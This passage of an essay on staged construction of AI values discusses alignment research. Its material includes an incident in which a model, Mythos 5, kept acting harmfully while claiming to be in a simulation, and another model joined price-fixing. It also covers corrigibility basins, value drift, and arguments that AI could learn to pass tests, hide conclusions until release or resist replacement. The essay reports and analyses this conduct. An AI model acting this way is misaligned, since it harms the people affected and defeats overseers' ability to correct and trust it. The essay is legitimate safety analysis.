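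Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Yet separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence without the rest of the task. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

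The case isn't a clean test of knowledge without motivation, because nobody can be sure what the model believed. In a simpler, earlier example, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing during a business exercise after describing it as unethical, so passing a test on business ethics wouldn't show that the model would refuse to fix prices. These settings were unusual, and in the cybersecurity exercises the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. But an insurer or a hospital would also want an AI to keep to its principles during a difficult task.

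### Would reasons first work better?

Language models learn most of what they know about people before their developers train them to behave in particular ways. This order resembles Bostrom's scaffolding, in which an AI acquires good concepts before its lasting goals, except that a language model starts with a prediction task instead of a temporary goal in the world. It is harder to know whether a model that learned the reasons for good conduct before practising it would behave better in unfamiliar situations than one that only practised.

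Betley and colleagues found indirect evidence that the reason for a behaviour matters. They also trained a model on the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The behaviour the model was trained on was nearly identical, but given an innocent reason for it, the model apparently learned something different about what kind of assistant it was.

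Nadaf's results cast some doubt on this. In the smaller model, the first step of training on the insecure code pushed it towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version did. But by the end of training, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the insecure code. If anything, the good reason increased misaligned answers. Perhaps a model has to be fairly capable to use the reason, though a difference this small may also be noise.

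Neither experiment tests whether order matters, because the models learned the reason and the behaviour together. A proper test would give two copies of a model the same examples of good conduct and the same explanations, but one copy would study the explanations first and the other would study them last. Researchers would then compare the copies in situations where the examples offered no direct guidance and doing the right thing meant failing at a task. Without that second condition, the test might only measure which copy was better at explaining itself.

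Anthropic has some evidence that extra training in good conduct carries over to new cases. Adding more of this training during reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that wasn't part of the training. But this finding is about the amount of training, so it doesn't show whether the order matters.

### Do we need a theory of values at all?

Language models' success at moral questions gives some support to an objection the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised in 2020. Shah agreed that people are confused about human values but doubted that building a safe AI requires resolving that confusion. He and his friends have no theory of human values, yet he considers them more or less aligned with him. He thought superintelligent AI systems that were otherwise like his friends would be broadly fine. On this view, working out how desire and empathy combine into values might be interesting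 but unnecessary.

The researcher he was answering replied that friends are safe partly because they can't do very much. He argued that people's mistakes tend to cancel out, whereas a dictator with good intentions can turn a small misunderstanding into a disaster, and gave Stalin's collectivisation of farms as an example. Shah doubted that such dictators meant well, and asked whether, by that reasoning, it would be better to make one's friends less intelligent. He expected that a well-intentioned superintelligence would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones.

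A stronger reply starts from how Shah knows that his friends are well-intentioned. He said that besides their behaviour, he relies on knowing how humans work in general and on imagining what he would do in their place. For an AI, he would want comparable knowledge of what its training encourages, along with tests from early on, while people could still understand the AI. Developers don't yet have enough of this knowledge. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave as it did, and the company's later investigation found no single cause.

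This reply shows that designers need to understand how an AI's motives form, not that they need a theory of human values. A friend who has kept his promises for twenty years is probably trustworthy, because we know roughly what keeps humans honest. The same record in a language model is weaker evidence, since a few thousand lines of bad code might change its character.

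## Do sound early stages make the later ones sound?

Hewson's plan for a kind machine has five stages. Suppose each one works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five work is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so a plan made of reliable steps would fail almost one time in four. In staged construction the steps aren't independent, but the answer is the same if 0.95 is each stage's chance of working given that everything before it has worked. A more doubtful assumption is that mistakes are permanent. A learner that noticed its mistakes and wanted to fix them could do much better.

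### Does each round shrink the error?

The evolutionary-psychology proposal relies on this kind of repair. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that an AI whose aims are close enough to ours will want to help us, and should therefore converge on human values as it studies them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument about *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that is willing to let people correct it. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he points out that an AI with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would like that idea to improve. Designers would then only have to get the AI into a *basin of attraction*, a region of starting points from which it moves towards the right values.

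A simple model shows what the two views disagree about. Suppose an AI departs from what people would want in some share of its decisions, and each round of learning multiplies that share by a factor k. If the share starts at 0.2, then after five rounds it is

0.2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.07 if k = 0.8

0.2 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 0.50 if k = 1.2

Starting closer to the target helps only a little. If k is 1.2, an initial error halved from 0.2 to 0.1 grows back to 0.2 in about four rounds.

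*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, by the same writer as the evolutionary-psychology proposal, sets out what would keep k below 1. The AI must be willing to change its own goals, the process that changes them must aim at what humans want, and the changes must make progress overall without taking the AI out of the basin. The essay acknowledges that an AI can't use its present goals to decide whether to replace them, because judging by those goals will always favour keeping them. It therefore proposes another standard. Living things get their purpose from evolution, but an AI is made, so its purpose comes from its makers and it should want to become whatever they were trying to build.

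This argument would probably persuade only an AI that already cared what its makers wanted. The essay largely concedes this, since it places an AI with no interest in what people want outside the basin. The self-correction view therefore applies to the later stages of building an AI's values and helps little with the early ones, when the system is still acquiring its first motives.

Even an AI that wants to improve could get worse. If it values something slightly different from human flourishing, it will get better at pursuing that, and may resist designers who try to replace it. It may also drift towards goals that are easier to satisfy, or lack an ingredient that matters only once the AI becomes more powerful.

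The people who correct the AI are another source of error. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* notes that overseers may have distorted values. For example, many powerful people prefer advisers who reinforce what they already believe. A corrigible AI might learn to be that kind of adviser, which would make its overseer more certain of those beliefs and the next round of corrections worse.

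A single factor is also too simple, because some errors may shrink while others grow. A commenter on the same essay guesses that the basin is thick in some dimensions and thin in others. Suppose the initial error is 0.20, of which 0.18 comes from errors that testers notice and 0.02 from errors they miss. Each round multiplies the first part by 0.8 and the second by 1.2. After five rounds the total has fallen to 0.11, so the process appears to be working. After fifteen rounds it has risen to 0.31, nearly all of it from the errors that testers missed.

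### When the learner's picture of the world changes

A learner built in stages gets some of its motives while its understanding is still crude. As its understanding improves, the things those motives were about may disappear from its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

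People have faced similar problems. Doctors once had little need to distinguish a living body from a beating heart. Then ventilators allowed hearts to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and doctors had to decide whether they had been trying to save the living body or the beating heart.

De Blanc's remedy is to translate the goal from the old model into the new one. In his test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five. A program searches for translations between the two corridors, one in each direction. They should let the agent convert a position from one corridor to the other, predict the result of a step there, convert back and get nearly the right answer. The translations must also preserve what the agent would see.

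In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one. The middle position corresponded to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at an end. If it had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give that position a value of 1 and the new middle position a value of about 0.5, so the agent would partly value a place it had never known about. That is harmless in a corridor, but if an AI's early concept of a person translated in the same way, the AI might count some people as half a person. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models.

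Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify concepts that are guaranteed to survive translation. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different internal concepts. One agent can be sure that its concept is recoverable from the other's if the concept meets two conditions:

- Anyone who knows the concept's value learns nothing more about one part of the observations from looking at another part.
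- Each part is enough on its own to work out the concept's value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner of the container, and once you know the temperature, knowing the detailed motion in one corner doesn't help you predict the motion in another. The result still holds approximately when a concept only roughly meets the conditions.

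This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal was to control temperature. It is less encouraging for human welfare, because a man may be cheerful at work and miserable at home, so no single part of his life is enough to work out how he is doing. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that such concepts don't always exist. Their guarantee requires the two models to agree about the relevant observations, but a learner often changes its model because the old one got some observations wrong.

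### Fixing values or leaving them open

A designer could try to avoid these problems by fixing the important values early, before the learner's picture of the world changes much. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes finds this as unsatisfactory as leaving the values open, and he calls the problem the value drift dilemma. If designers fix a value such as "torture is bad", they prevent the AI from growing morally, and the value may be brittle when technology and ideas change radically. If they leave it open, they can't predict what the AI will want later.

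He describes a related dilemma about training. If an AI keeps learning from a system that labels its actions as honest or dishonest, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops learning from the labels at some point, its later discoveries will change what the earlier lessons mean, as in de Blanc's example.

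Byrnes says that for some time he rejected each plan because of one side of a dilemma, then rejected its replacement because of the other. He now regards both dilemmas as unavoidable problems that humanity would face even without AI, and he leans towards leaving values open. He hopes that a far-sighted AI would take care to preserve what matters to it.

This answer seems right for an AI that already has good values, because it would have a reason to watch for drift. But an AI with slightly bad values would have the same reason to preserve them, so foresight could keep k close to 1 without lowering it further.

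Locking in an AI's values also requires designers to choose the right moment. Byrnes doubts that they could stop the relevant training after an AI has learned to win approval honestly but before it has learned to win it deceptively. He expects an AI to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because seeming honest affects people's reactions straight away.

Early training can settle some things about a language model without anyone deciding that it should. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models with 3 to 8 billion parameters as they learned first to imitate example answers and then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They use "values" to mean the stances a model takes on subjects such as immigration and abortion, which is much narrower than what the model cares about. They measured these stances with 550 questions on 11 topics.

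The first stage had a large and rapid effect. Training on real conversations with a chatbot raised one model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained on a different set of examples. The second stage usually had a smaller effect, although one method raised the probability of supportive answers about climate change by 0.27.

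The changes were smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data took similar stances, so the models had little to learn from the difference. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs with clearly different stances, the second stage could change the models' stances. The effects of an early stage, good or bad, may therefore last simply because nothing later counteracts them. A designer who wants a later stage to correct an earlier mistake has to give the learner examples in which that mistake makes a visible difference.

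### Learning where values come from

Arguments could be one source of pressure on early values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that use the evolutionary origin of our values to cast doubt on them. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill, because it gave us values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

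Some of these arguments target all moral values, and others target only particular ones, such as favouring our own species or wanting wrongdoers to suffer. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them work. Dale and Saad's warning doesn't depend on whether they do, because an AI could change its values in response to a bad argument.

They consider several ways for designers to deal with this and find problems with all of them. Removing the arguments from an AI's training data probably wouldn't work, because the premises are scattered throughout biology and philosophy and a capable AI could reconstruct the arguments from them. It might also notice the gap and conclude that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good.

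If the AI first met the arguments after its release, its values could shift when nobody was testing them. If designers taught it to accept some of the arguments during training, it might apply the lesson too widely. For example, an AI that learned to distrust favouritism towards humans as a product of tribal instincts might then reject people's special concern for their friends and families. It might also hide its conclusions until after its release. Dale and Saad compare this to a child with a strict religious upbringing who keeps her doubts to herself until she can explore them freely.

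The evolutionary-psychology proposal seems especially exposed, since it tells the AI to study where human values came from. A partial defence is that the proposal asks the AI to serve the values people have, without claiming that those values are correct. A waiter can bring the right bottle without believing that the customer's taste in wine is justified, and learning that the taste is an accident of evolution gives him no reason to bring a different one.

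The defence is weaker where the proposal has the AI ask what people would want if they knew more, as it does with harmful tastes. Better-informed people would know where their values came from, and some might change their minds. The AI would have to predict which debunking arguments would persuade such people, and a mistake could affect much of what it tried to do.

Not every such change would be a mistake. Some philosophers think that evolutionary arguments undermine selfish values but not concern for everyone's welfare, and an AI that accepted this might become kinder. The same lesson could therefore reduce the error or increase it, and designers who disagreed about the philosophy would disagree about which had happened.

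### Good parts and a bad whole

A system can also go wrong without any of its parts changing. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to supervise an AI whose work is too complicated for people to judge. The AI would learn to split a hard task into pieces that a human-level system could solve and check, and then put the solutions together. People would keep updating the human-level system as their values changed. The plan depends on the paper's *part-to-complete generalization hypothesis* that if the solutions to the pieces fit human values, the complete solution will too.

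The proposal's own example shows how sound early stages could still lead to an unsound later one. An AI has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It can ask a person which restaurants they like, find one that everybody likes, and book a table, and each of these abilities is sound on its own. If it uses them in that order, it makes one booking. But it could also book every restaurant that anyone mentions and look for the overlap afterwards. If five guests each name three restaurants, it could book as many as fifteen tables for one dinner.

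The hypothesis is about pieces of a task, whereas staged construction combines capacities and motives. The same difficulty applies, because testing each part doesn't test how the system combines them. Tong and colleagues, for instance, had to run their agent with both empathy and a penalty for damage to find out that the two worked together.

Mai and colleagues suggest three ways to make good combinations more likely. Designers could allow only simple ways of combining the pieces, which in the restaurant example might rule out booking inside a loop. They could avoid making the pieces too small, since smaller pieces leave more of the difficult decisions to the combining step. Or they could have the AI summarise its whole plan for the human-level system to judge, although an AI that had planned badly might also summarise badly.

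They expect the hypothesis to hold to some extent but say researchers need to measure it. They propose an experiment in which people who aren't experts in a subject give feedback on the parts of a task, and researchers then check how good the complete solution is. They report no results of their own, and nobody appears to have published a direct test since. It is reasonable to hope the hypothesis is true, but there is very little evidence for or against it so far.

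### Checking a stage before starting the next

Designers should test each stage before building on it, under conditions closer to those of the next stage than to those of the stage just completed. For example, a system that has learned to read toddlers' desires from their faces should be tested with a toddler who is hiding something before it moves on to adults. Designers should also repeat the earlier tests after every later stage, since later training can undo what the system has learned. They should test the components together as well as separately.

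Such checks would catch many faults, but in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen argues that they would miss the most important ones. He imagines someone who has to build a new kind of cargo ship and can test it only on a lake. The builder soon finds and fixes leaks and poor handling. But the ship has to survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, and tests on the lake can't show whether it will, so the builder needs a theory of what waves and salt do to a hull.

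Gillen's equivalent of the storm is an AI that has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. He compares some of the hidden faults to ordinary features of human psychology. For example, a girl may keep habits that please her parents and teachers for years, then drop some of them when she works out which habits she endorses. Training makes the problem worse, because the easiest way to remove a fault is to train against examples of it, and the AI may learn only to pass the test.

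He considers the reply that designers could go through every change slowly, testing and correcting as they go. He thinks this fails once the AI can recognise a test. He agrees that better tools for looking inside models would improve the odds, but expects the benefit to level off once designers have fixed the problems they can see. He thinks this path is almost guaranteed to fail.

The ship example is a good argument that passing early tests isn't enough. The claim that failure is nearly certain is less well supported. Gillen bases it on his attempts to imagine faults that testing would miss, and he acknowledges that someone looking for such faults may overestimate the risk. Shipbuilders also learned much of their theory from ships that sank, a method that designers of a very powerful AI would want to avoid.

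A mathematical result supports part of his case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. An honest AI says what it believes, while another says whatever its graders would judge to be true. As long as the graders are right, the two give the same answers, so the training can't favour the honest one.

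An honest AI and one that reports what its graders would believe give different answers when the graders are wrong. Suppose both AIs learn that a wind gauge has jammed at zero during a gale, but the graders don't know this. The honest AI reports strong wind, while the other reports none, because the graders would trust the gauge. A test of whether an AI cares about people would have the same weakness. A system that wants people to do well and one that wants its testers to *think* people are doing well would behave identically until they could help or harm people without the testers noticing.

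The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. It also allows for checks that don't rely on behaviour. One such check is to monitor a model's internal activity for signs like the "desperate" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't always show in the model's written reasoning.

But designers can find a dangerous desire only if the system already has it. Gillen points out that a person may not think of pursuing an ambition until it comes within reach. Similarly, a system could pass an honest and thorough inspection in its second stage, then form a dangerous desire in its fourth, when it first understands what it can do.
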